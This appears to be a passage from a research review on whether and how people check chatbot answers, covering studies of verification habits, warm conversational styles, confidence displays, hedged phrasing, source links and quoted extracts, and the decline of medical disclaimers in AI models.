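Yazan and colleagues' experiment with 199 people, mentioned earlier, directly recorded whether participants checked a chatbot's answers. Participants answered six multiple-choice general knowledge questions, such as which non-primate animal first recognised itself in a mirror. Each page showed an answer from a chatbot running on GPT-4.1 (a 2025 model) and had a button that opened a Google search for the question. Participants could also use any other website or chatbot, and a browser extension logged the pages they opened.

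Most participants either checked every answer or checked none. Of the participants, 82 opened at least one ordinary web page for each of the six questions, and 63 never opened one. Participants were no more likely to open a page when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right.

Few participants followed the chatbot's own links, which made up about 1% of the non-AI pages they visited. In the survey, however, reviewing the chatbot's sources was one of the most common ways people said they checked answers. The search button probably drew participants away from the links, so the 1% may be lower than in ordinary use. Still, it suggests that many people who say they review the sources don't often open them.

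The experiment may overstate how much people check at home. Participants had agreed to let researchers watch their browsing, and most people who started the survey left when they learned about the extension. Those who stayed also earned a small bonus for accuracy. On the other hand, nobody's health or savings depended on the mirror question, and people might check more when they have a frightening symptom.

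### Trust, familiarity and knowledge of chatbots

In the same experiment, people who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open ordinary web pages. They were also less likely to consult another AI tool, but more likely to send follow-up messages to the chatbot that gave the answer. One participant wrote, "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it."

Yazan and colleagues describe participants' trust as prior trust, but they measured it after the task. Half the chatbot's answers were wrong, so participants who checked and found errors may have reported less trust because of them. The questionnaire asked about chatbots in general, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The safest conclusion is that trust and checking are closely linked, and that differences between people explain far more of the variation in checking than differences between questions.

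The table shows how several characteristics affected the odds of a correct final answer. Each figure compares someone one standard deviation above average with an average participant. Typically, about one person in six scores at least that far above average. A figure of 2 means the odds were twice as high, and 0.5 means they were half as high. The figures are converted from the results that Yazan and colleagues report.

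| Higher than average | When the chatbot was right | When the chatbot was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in chatbots | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Familiarity with the topic | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Belief that the question was hard for the chatbot | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Knowledge of chatbots | 0.9 (not significant) | 1.5 |
| Confidence in own answer | 1.1 (not significant) | 1.5 |
| Number of ordinary web pages opened | 0.9 (not significant) | 1.1 (not significant) |

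Trust made people more likely to accept answers, whether right or wrong. Familiarity with the topic had the same effect, even though people who know a subject should be better at spotting mistakes. This may be because participants rated their own familiarity. Someone who has read a little about elephants may feel familiar with the topic and find a wrong answer plausible. The same could be true of a novice who has read a few articles about index funds.

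In Yazan and colleagues' study, participants who said they understood AI terms better did not check the chatbot's answers more often, but they were more likely to reach the right answer when the chatbot was wrong. The researchers suggest that these participants were more critical of what they found. Self-rated understanding had no clear effect when the chatbot was right, so it doesn't seem to have made people reject good answers.

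The belief that a question was too hard for the chatbot had the largest effect. But participants rated difficulty after answering, so some probably called a question hard because they had just found a web page that contradicted the chatbot.

### The effort of checking

Checking takes time and usually finds nothing wrong. Suppose a chatbot is wrong in one answer out of 20 and each check takes five minutes. A user who checks everything will spend an average of 100 minutes for each error found, even if the checks catch every error. Few people would do that for recipes, and the habit of not checking recipes may carry over to medication doses.

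Direct evidence on whether effort discourages checking is mixed. In Warren and colleagues' survey, people were close to neutral on whether checking took too much time, averaging 2.92 on a five-point agreement scale. In the logged experiment, participants sent the chatbot fewer messages as the task went on, probably because they were tired, but they opened web pages as often at the end as at the beginning. Six questions in about 20 minutes may be too few to tire people who habitually check.

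### Warm and chatty answers

Half of Yazan and colleagues' participants saw a warm version of the chatbot. It added emojis and emotional words to the same answers, began with "Amazing question!" and offered to explore the topic further. When the chatbot was wrong, the odds of agreeing with it were about twice as high for the warm version as for the neutral one. Only seven of the 199 participants mentioned warmth when explaining how they decided what to trust, and four of those said it had put them off.

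Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases overreliance in particular. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the warm version raised agreement with right answers nearly as much as agreement with wrong ones, though the increase for right answers narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth may make people agree more whether the answer is right or wrong. Warmth also had no significant effect on accuracy. Each question had three wrong options, so some of the people the warm chatbot persuaded might otherwise have chosen a different wrong answer.

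In a larger experiment on conversational style, reported in *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 adults that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. The assistant then gave them false information, including the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. According to the Russian newspaper Век, in *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), the assistant had two versions, and only the chattier one greeted people, made small talk, remembered details from earlier in the conversation and displayed its replies letter by letter.

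People found the chattier assistant more credible because it seemed less cold and machine-like, not because they thought it was more accurate or objective.

Liao and Sundar also varied whether people were warned about the claims or could check them. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. A second group had to click a button to check the information before continuing, a third could ignore the button, and a fourth had no way to check. The icon alone did not reduce trust, but people who clicked the button found the claims less credible. Of the 122 people who could ignore the button, 61 clicked it.

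People who chose to click the button may already have been more sceptical, but the compulsory version avoids that problem because everyone in that group had to click. The result is still weak evidence of how people check answers at home. The button was part of the assistant and took one click, whereas a user with a real symptom has to think of a search, find a page and interpret it. Because the assistant's claims were false, the experiment also can't show how the button would affect trust in true ones.

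Other studies suggest that a pleasant manner influences people without making the advice better. The extraverted financial adviser described earlier was more popular than the conscientious one despite giving worse advice. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. People who reported on a questionnaire that they enjoy thinking hard about problems were the best at resisting.

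### Why a check can fail

In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who opened more ordinary web pages were no more accurate than people who opened fewer. This was partly because the researchers chose the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer, so people who checked often found the same mistake. For example, the chatbot told some participants that Venezuela has the second-highest plant biodiversity in South America. The correct answer was Colombia, but Wikipedia's page on the subject also put Venezuela ahead.

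This understates how useful web search would be against an error found only in the chatbot's reply, such as an invented savings account, but it is a fair test for popular misconceptions, which are common in health and finance. Yazan and colleagues cite five earlier experiments in which searching online to evaluate false or misleading news articles made people 18–22% more likely to rate them as true.

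A check can also fail because the user searches using the chatbot's words. The woman whose chatbot gave her the 72-hour limit for emergency contraception might search for "morning-after pill 72 hours" and find reputable pages that confirm the figure. If she searched for what still works after 82 hours, she would be more likely to find the methods the chatbot left out.

Some users check an answer by asking the same chatbot whether it is sure. This is a weak check, because the model may repeat its mistake, as ChatGPT did with the outdated limit for savings protection, or change a correct answer because the user seems to doubt it.

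Novices may not be able to judge the sources a chatbot provides. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes a study in which researchers asked six chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, common questions about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy. Clinics sell stem cell treatments for all three conditions, and the chatbots directed users to potentially misleading information from private medical providers. A parent who opened such a page would see a medical provider that appears to support the chatbot's answer, and might not realise that the provider profits from the treatment.

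### When a second chatbot helps

In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, participants who consulted other AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines, were more accurate overall. The researchers therefore suggest using a second AI to check the first.

The detailed results give that advice only weak support. When the chatbot was right, opening more AI sources significantly improved accuracy, with each standard deviation increase multiplying the odds of a correct answer by about 1.7. When the chatbot was wrong, the odds were multiplied by only 1.1, which could be due to chance. Consulting a second AI seems to have helped people accept correct answers more than it helped them reject wrong ones.

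The benefit may also come from the kind of person who uses several tools. People who generally opened more AI sources were more accurate, but they did no better on the questions where they opened more sources than their own average. If the second AI's answer improved accuracy, they should have done better on those questions.

A second chatbot is less useful as a check if it makes the same mistake as the first. ChatGPT and Copilot both missed the false Isa allowance in the 2025 test by Which?, so a saver who checked one with the other would have felt safer and still been wrong. When two chatbots disagree, the user at least learns that there is something to look up. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the models learn from much of the same text and may search the same pages.

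### How overreliance looks from the outside

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for signs of overreliance in how people use a mouse and keyboard. They had 77 people, with an average age of 22, use a GPT-4 chatbot for three tasks: ranking items by importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarising a scientific article and planning a trip to Copenhagen. They had told the chatbot to include plausible errors, such as wrong admission prices, and to defend them if anyone objected. They measured how far the errors affected each person's final work.

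In the trip-planning task, people who kept more errors copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and rarely edited the text. Those who kept fewer copied less and sometimes revised what they pasted.

Participants who did well also tended to read the task before turning to the chatbot. Some had a rough answer in mind by then, which they could compare with the reply. In the survival task, participants who did well read the chatbot's response and then ranked the items themselves, while those who relied on it too much went back to it for each item. One of the more independent participants asked about conditions on the moon and worked out the ranking from that. A more reliant one asked for the ranking and then discussed the controversial points with the chatbot.

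A small group of participants in the survival task paused for a long time, typed a question to the chatbot, deleted some of it and then accepted the wrong answer. Doubt alone did not protect them, because they turned to the same chatbot that had given the wrong answer.

These patterns are associations, and nobody has shown that reading more slowly or pasting less would make a person safer. Liu and colleagues selected 18 clear clusters of behaviour from 154. They also told participants to use the chatbot or risk losing some of their pay, which may have pushed people to rely on it. Copying is a poor sign of reliance in health questions, where people act on an answer without pasting it anywhere. Forming a view before reading the reply and asking for the facts behind a recommendation seem more likely to apply there.

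### A man who replaced salt with bromide

In August 2025 Audrey Eichenberger and two colleagues published a case report in Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases about a 60-year-old man who acted on something he had read in ChatGPT. He had no history of psychiatric illness when he came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He was very thirsty but distrusted the water staff offered him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to leave, and the doctors had him held for psychiatric care.

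After his condition improved, a man hospitalised with bromide poisoning explained that he had read about the harmful effects of table salt, which is sodium chloride. He found plenty of advice on cutting down on sodium but none on cutting out chloride, so he decided to try it himself. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. Bromide builds up in the body and can cause confusion, paranoia and hallucinations. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, when the normal range is 0.9 to 7.3, and he spent three weeks in hospital. Such poisonings were common when doctors used bromide as a sedative, but are now rare.

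Nobody outside the conversation knows what ChatGPT told the patient. His doctors never saw the chat and inferred from the dates that he had used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. He might have asked about food, or he might have asked what can replace chloride and received an answer meant for cleaning products. The reply may have contained a warning that he ignored. When the doctors asked GPT-3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know.

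The case shows how a statement that is true in chemistry can become dangerous when a user applies it to his diet. Asking whether bromide can replace chloride might only have confirmed the patient's idea. He needed to ask whether sodium bromide is safe to eat, which a pharmacist could have answered quickly. The case doesn't prove that ChatGPT recommended eating bromide, and one patient can't show how often such things happen.

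### Rejecting good answers

People can also come to harm by doubting a chatbot's correct advice. Surveys and news reports seldom include these cases, because a patient is unlikely to blame a chatbot whose advice she ignored.

Yazan and colleagues found clear signs of underreliance. When the chatbot was right, participants who thought the question was too hard for it had much lower odds of answering correctly. The same belief helped them when the chatbot was wrong, but across all six questions it slightly lowered their accuracy, even though the chatbot was wrong on half of them. Current chatbots are right far more often than that on common questions, so general scepticism would lower their users' accuracy more.

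Yazan and colleagues also count it as underreliance when people consult the web for every question and always prefer what they find there. But a user who looks up a correct answer, confirms it and follows it has relied on the chatbot appropriately and lost only a few minutes. People who habitually opened more web pages were no less accurate than the rest. Checking does harm when someone treats any disagreement as proof against the chatbot and gives up a right answer because an outdated or mistaken web page contradicts it.

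## Showing uncertainty and sources

In the experiment that logged people's browsing, participants were no more likely to check a wrong answer than a right one. A chatbot could help people decide which answers to check by showing how likely each answer is to be correct, or what it is based on. Researchers use the term "uncertainty display" for a percentage, label, highlight or phrase that shows this likelihood. Such a display helps only if the estimate is accurate and the user understands it.

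### Where a confidence figure comes from

Suppose a saver asks how much of her money the UK's compensation scheme would repay if her bank failed. The chatbot answers "£120,000" and adds that it is 85% confident. The software could have produced the 85% figure in several ways.

The model computes a probability for each token it might write next, so the software can look up how likely the model was to write "£120,000". But a probable answer can be false. A model trained mostly on pages from before the limit rose might give the old figure, £85,000, a high probability. It might also split the probability between two wordings of the same correct answer, making each look doubtful. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) note in *I'm Not Sure, But* that this probability may not match what users expect, and that the chance that the answer is correct may be more useful to them.

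Another method is to ask the model the same question ten times and count how many replies agree. If the model is making up an answer, the replies will often differ. But if it learned a mistake from many pages, it may repeat that mistake all ten times.

The software can also ask the model to rate its confidence as a number. The model generates that number in the same way as the rest of its text, and research that Kim and colleagues cite suggests that LLMs are often overconfident. The chatbots in the psychiatric audit were overconfident about the emergencies they missed.

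A chatbot that searches the web can base its confidence on how many pages agree and who published them. This helps with recent changes, such as a new compensation limit. However, websites often copy one another, so ten pages that agree may all have taken an outdated figure from the same source.

### What calibration means

Calibration is the match between a chatbot's stated confidence and the share of its answers that are right. Of 100 answers a chatbot gives with 85% confidence, 85 should be right. If only 65 are, a user who accepts them all expects 15 mistakes and gets 35. If 97 are right, the chatbot is underconfident, and the user may reject correct answers or waste time checking them.

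A calibrated figure can still be useless for deciding what to check. A chatbot that is right 85% of the time could mark every answer 85% and be calibrated. Suppose it marks 60 of 100 answers 95% and the other 40 answers 70%, and that both figures are accurate. Three of the answers marked 95% will be wrong, and so will 12 of those marked 70%. A user who checked only the 40 answers marked 70% could catch 12 of the 15 mistakes. Checking 40 answers at random would catch about six.

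A chatbot can also be calibrated on average but overconfident on one subject, such as drug doses. A novice is unlikely to notice, because one right or wrong answer doesn't show whether a stated confidence of 85% is accurate. She would need to know the outcomes of many similar answers.

### How often models guess

The clearest way for a model to show uncertainty is to say that it doesn't know. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes a test of this by Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that compares AI models. Models answer factual questions without searching the web. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong guesses among the questions that a model doesn't answer correctly, including those it declines to answer.

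The rates below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (both 2026).

| Model | Published | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | 55% |
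| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 59% |

A rate of 50% does not mean that half of a model's answers are wrong. Out of 100 questions, Argon answered 48 correctly, got about two wrong and declined to answer about 50. Carbon declined fewer, about 37, and gave both more correct answers (58) and more wrong ones (about five).

The October article reports an overall score of 48 for Claude Opus 5.5 but not its accuracy. For both Gemini models, the overall score is close to the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. If the same holds for Opus, it answered about 65 of 100 questions correctly and about 17 incorrectly. Opus would then have given more right answers than either Gemini model, but about 21% of the answers it gave would have been wrong, compared with 7% for Carbon and 4% for Argon. Opus might suit an expert who can spot mistakes, but a novice might be safer with a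 model that declines to answer more often.

Newer models don't always guess less. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, but GPT-6.2 Astra's rate in November was higher than its predecessor's. The September figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table because Artificial Analysis (2026) has since removed test questions that were public or had become too easy.

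The rates probably overstate how often people get wrong answers to everyday questions, because the test is hard and doesn't allow web searches. They are also weak evidence about what most people could use in October, when Google was offering Argon and Carbon only to selected users.

### Percentages and labels

In March 2025, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 and showed them mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine's side effects. Some mock-ups gave the chatbot's confidence as 85% or 30%, and others as "high" or "low". Most interviewees preferred the percentages, which seemed more exact.

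Participants disagreed about what the percentages meant. Some took "85%" as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during the interview.

These readings lead to different behaviour. Someone who thinks there is a 15% chance that a drug dose is wrong has good reason to phone a pharmacist, but someone who thinks the chatbot has verified the dose has none. Labels such as "high" avoid false precision, but users have to guess whether "high" means 70% or 99%.

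In June 2025, Warren and colleagues tested such displays in their experiment with 5,151 American AI users. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a sliding block or the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

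The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of six designs:

- no indicator
- a small label saying that confidence was high or low
- the same information in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage (85% or 30%)
- icons showing that the answer had sources
- source icons with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt

The displays showed high or low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right. People rated the accuracy of answers shown with high confidence at 3.77 out of 5, compared with 3.62 for those shown with low confidence. Ratings of right and wrong answers differed by about the same amount, so the displayed confidence affected people's judgements about as much as whether the answer was right. There was no sign that high confidence raised ratings less for wrong answers than for right ones.

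Differences between the designs were small, and ratings often did not differ from those for the screenshot with no indicator. Participants trusted percentages least, significantly less than small labels or source icons, even though the interviewees had preferred percentages. The results combine the high and low versions of each design, so percentages may have been rated lowest because "30%" sounds worse than "low confidence".

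These differences disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. Trust then rose by an average of 0.45 points for right answers and fell by 1.42 for wrong ones. Trust fell further when the chatbot had shown high confidence in a wrong answer, and Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious displays may be preferable. Outside an experiment, though, nobody tells users right away whether an answer was right. Someone deciding whether to take a dose has only her first impression to go on, and the displays did affect first impressions.

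People were more sceptical of the medical answers than of the others, whichever display they saw. The medical answers averaged 3.60 for accuracy, compared with 3.73 for gardening and 3.75 for mathematics. This may be partly because both medical answers included advice to consult a professional, which the basic versions of the gardening and mathematics answers did not. The extra scepticism did not make people any better at telling the right dose from the wrong one. Because participants only rated a screenshot, the experiment can't show whether they would have followed the advice.

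### Highlighted passages

A single percentage covers a whole reply, even if the diagnosis is well established and the dose is a guess. Highlighting can show which part is doubtful, but the user has to work out whether a highlight means "check this" or "this is confirmed", and may assume that unhighlighted text is safe. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees suggested putting the doubtful parts in bold, with a request to check them.

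Warren and colleagues cite two experiments on highlighting. In one, highlighting text according to how factual it was made answers easier to check and increased people's trust. In the other, highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct answers.

Highlighting can't show users what a reply leaves out. The woman whose chatbot told her to take the morning-after pill within 72 hours could have seen every word marked as reliable and still not have learned about ulipristal or the copper IUD.

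### Hedged phrases

Chatbots can also express doubt in words, which people tend to find more natural than numbers. People still have to work out how much doubt a phrase conveys, and small changes in wording can greatly affect how much they rely on an answer. In a trivia task reported in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on the answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of the time when it began "I am certain it's". The rate was 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 80% for "I'm pretty certain it's". All the listed figures are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so chance may explain part of the gap between 52% and 80%.

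Kim and colleagues tested hedging on medical questions in September 2023. They had 404 Americans answer eight difficult yes-or-no questions, using any resources they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional search tool called "AI System A", based on real replies from Microsoft's Copilot. The tool was wrong on four of the eight questions.

One group saw the answers without hedges. For a second group, half the answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For a third, half began with a general phrase, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers chose which answers to hedge at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was right.

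People who saw the tool express doubt in the first person agreed with it 74.8% of the time, compared with 80.9% for those who saw no hedges. They were also more accurate, at 72.8% compared with 63.9%. Doubt expressed in general phrases had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant. People without the tool were about as accurate as the first-person group, at 74.2%, but they would probably have done worse than people using a tool that was right more often.

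An exploratory analysis separated the questions that the tool got right from those it got wrong.

| Share of participants' answers that were correct | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| Tool without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| General group, answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
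| General group, answers with a hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

People in the first-person group were better at rejecting even unhedged wrong answers (43.6%, compared with 33.0% for people who never saw hedges). Seeing "I'm not sure" on some answers may have made them more careful with all of them. The general phrases had a larger effect on the answers they accompanied, but apparently no effect on the other wrong answers.

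The wording also affected how people explained the tool's doubt. In the first-person group, 20.7% attributed the doubt to the tool's limits, compared with 7.4% in the general group. People in the general group more often thought the question was hard or the evidence conflicting. "It's not clear" can sound as if doctors don't know either, which gives the reader less reason to look elsewhere. A few participants thought the tool was hedging only to avoid blame.

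First-person doubt also made people less willing to use the tool. They rated their willingness at 2.91 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.25 among people who saw no hedges. A company that wants people to keep using its chatbot therefore has a commercial reason not to hedge. Microsoft, where most of the researchers worked, recommends that designers use first-person doubt, but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and need testing with real users.

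### Links and explanations

A link lets the user check an answer, but she has to judge whether the page is reliable and whether it supports what the chatbot wrote. If she doesn't open the link, she may assume the answer is sound because it has one.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of links and explanations on 308 Americans in August 2024. Participants answered factual questions with help from a fictional model called "Theta", which was wrong half the time. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water. Theta's answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

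| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People tended to find the wrong answers more plausible to begin with, because the study used questions that most people get wrong. An explanation raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Links without an explanation raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones.

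In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues had 80 crowdworkers check factual claims. Those who read a model's explanation worked faster than those who used a search engine and were about as accurate, but they relied on the model too much when its explanation was wrong.

Chatbots nearly always explain their answers, so the last row of the table is the closest to ordinary use. With both an explanation and links, people still accepted 76.9% of the wrong answers, about six percentage points less than with an explanation alone.

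Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and 45 opened links in all four tasks that offered them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the correct answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who saw links but didn't open them. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, which could explain some of the difference.

The links in this experiment led to real pages that were relevant and mostly accurate, so people who opened them could often find Theta's mistake. Opening the link won't help if a chatbot took its mistake from the page it cites, as can happen with the stem cell clinics.

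Contradictions in an explanation can also alert people that an answer is wrong. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it didn't. The contradictions arose by chance in three questions, so differences between the questions may explain some of that gap.

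Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find contradictions and highlight them. Highlighting might work less well in a long reply about health or investments, where a novice may not understand the statements well enough to see why they can't both be true.

### Quoted extracts

Quoting the relevant sentences from a source saves the user from opening the page to find them. Warren and colleagues' interviewees liked this because it showed exactly which part of the answer came from the source. The user still has to judge whether the quote proves the claim or only covers the same subject.

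Even doctors find that difficult, according to an August 2026 study by Chanda and colleagues. Forty-six dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions on their own. They then saw answers from an LLM, Llama-4 Scout, with extracts from guidelines and textbooks. They judged whether each extract supported the LLM's answer and could change their own. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

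When physicians were wrong at first and the model was right, they switched to the right answer in 76.9% of cases if they thought at least one extract supported it, and in 34.0% if they thought none did. When physicians were right at first and the model was wrong, they kept their answer in 92.0% of cases if they thought no extract supported the model. This fell to 34.8% if they thought one did, so they gave up a right answer in 15 of those 23 cases.

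These associations may not be causal, because physicians judged for themselves whether an extract supported the answer, after seeing that answer. Some may have been unsure of their first choice, which could have made them more willing both to see support in the extract and to switch. The figures for wrong advice also come from only 48 decisions, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger.

The physicians had reason to pay attention to the extracts. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, the model was right 92.9% of the time when most of them saw support for its answer, and 65.8% of the time when they didn't. However, those percentages work out to about 24 wrong answers, 11 of which seemed to have support. Someone who checked only the answers without apparent support would have missed nearly half the mistakes.

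The result matters for novices because they know less than the physicians and are less able to notice that an extract about the right drug doesn't establish the right dose. Extracts also look like the evidence people are often advised to ask for. Chanda and colleagues cite an earlier study in which citations increased non-experts' trust in answers even when the researchers had picked the citations at random.

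But the percentages may not apply to novices. The study required physicians to read and rate every extract, with the relevant sentences highlighted and the source's name hidden. At home, most people wouldn't open the source, and those who did could see who published it. Many novices also start without an answer of their own, so they would be more likely to form a wrong view from a misleading extract than to abandon a correct one.

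### When a display makes trust more accurate

Showing uncertainty could help people catch more mistakes in less time by letting them check only the doubtful answers. But it can also change how much people trust an answer without helping them tell right from wrong, as happened in Warren and colleagues' experiment.

The displays in that experiment contained no useful information, though, so it shows that people respond to stated confidence, but not what would happen if the confidence were accurate. Suppose the displays had always shown high confidence for right answers and low confidence for wrong ones. If the two effects add up, the gap in ratings between right and wrong answers would have doubled from about 0.15 to 0.3 points out of 5, so even a perfect display of this kind would have helped people only a little.

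Hedging too often can do harm. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, adding first-person doubt to an answer lowered people's accuracy by 3.0 percentage points when the tool was right and raised it by 8.4 points when it was wrong. At those rates, hedging improves accuracy only if the hedged answers are right less than about 74% of the time. If a chatbot that is right 95% of the time added "I'm not sure" to every answer, its users' accuracy would fall by about 2.4 points. The estimates are imprecise, so the exact threshold is uncertain, but a chatbot should save its hedges for answers that are unusually likely to be wrong.

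Links to accurate sources don't involve the same trade-off, and they have the best evidence of increasing agreement with right answers while reducing agreement with wrong ones. Adding links to Theta's explanations did both, although the rise for right answers was only 1.7 points and could be due to chance. Showing links without an explanation would protect people better against the chatbot's mistakes but would make a good chatbot less useful. If Theta had been right 95% of the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have answered about 77% of questions correctly with an explanation and links, and about 71% with links alone.

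When chatbots expressed doubt in the first person, people's acceptance of wrong answers fell more than their acceptance of right ones. Self-contradictory explanations also made people less likely to accept wrong answers, but nobody has tested whether pointing out contradictions would put them off right ones too. These experiments have not shown that percentages or labels reduce acceptance of wrong answers more than right ones.

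These calculations count every mistake equally, but accepting bad advice about a sudden headache can be far worse than rejecting good advice about hay fever. A chatbot therefore has reason to express doubt more readily when it tells someone that a dangerous symptom can wait, even if this makes its users slightly less accurate overall.

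## Warnings, refusals and referrals

A user who learns that an answer is doubtful still has to decide what to do next. Chatbots can respond to risky questions in four ways, which leave the user with different amounts of work. For example, the woman with the sudden headache might ask whether she can sleep it off.

| Response | What the chatbot might do | What she still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | Add "I'm an AI, not a doctor" to its usual advice | Judge whether the warning matters this time and decide where else to ask |
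| Refusal | Decline to discuss medical questions | Start again elsewhere, knowing no more than before |
| Referral | Tell her to go to an emergency department now, and why | Believe it, get there and describe her symptoms again |
| Handover | Connect her to a nurse who can read the conversation | Agree, and keep answering questions |

Handing a user over to a person is the most expensive option for a company because someone has to be on duty to take over, while a disclaimer costs almost nothing because the same sentence fits every conversation.

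### How disclaimers became rare

*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) measured how often models add a medical disclaimer. The researchers asked 17 models 500 health questions that people often type into search engines, asking each one three times. The 2022 model included a disclaimer in 26.3% of replies. The average fell to 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

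The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and most of the 2024 average comes from Gemini 1.5 Flash, which added disclaimers to 57.2% of its replies. But the rate also fell among OpenAI's own models, from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4 and zero for GPT-4.5.

A reply counted as having a disclaimer only if it stated that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. Advice to consult a physician did not count, so the decline in disclaimers doesn't show that models stopped advising people to see doctors.

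Even when chatbots commonly added disclaimers, they rarely did so on some of the most dangerous questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo added disclaimers to 80.7% of its replies about mental health, but to only 13.7% of those about emergencies and 0.3% of those about medicine safety.

No one appears to have repeated this count with the models of late 2026. The closest evidence is *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, September 2026), an audit of 17 chatbots that covers only conversations about suicidal thoughts. After users turned down outside help, the chatbots acknowledged their own limits in 35.5% of replies on average. The rate was 93.9% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 1.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. In four of the five pairs of old and new versions, the newer version acknowledged its limits less often.

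These audits tested models through programming interfaces, so they did not cover the "AI can make mistakes" notice that apps such as ChatGPT and Gemini display on screen. Most users now see this notice far more often than a disclaimer in the reply itself.

### Whether disclaimers change anything

A fixed disclaimer seems to do very little. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) had Americans read a misleading ChatGPT article on trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. Some then saw ChatGPT's disclaimer, which told them to check important information. It did not significantly change their trust in AI or how much the article influenced their reasoning. A longer passage on why AI makes mistakes lowered people's general trust in AI, but the article still influenced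 them about as much.

In a second experiment, correcting the article's claims did reduce its influence. A chatbot can't easily add such a correction to its own answer, because it would first have to identify the wrong claim.

More detailed warnings can lower trust without helping people decide when to use a chatbot. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, randomly assigned 500 American adults to see either the usual one-line warning or a series of cards. Each card described one risk, gave an example from a health conversation and explained what was wrong with the chatbot's reply. Average trust in AI for health information was 2.73 out of 5 among people who saw the cards and 3.13 among those who saw the one-line warning. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks.

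But the cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. Their average confidence was 3.85 out of 5, compared with 3.97 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. People who scored higher on a short test of AI knowledge were more confident after seeing the cards, whereas people who don't enjoy effortful thinking were less confident. The cards also made people more likely to prefer a search engine for medical questions, but not for emotional companionship. Everyone in the comparison group saw the usual line, so the experiment can't show whether the line has any effect of its own.

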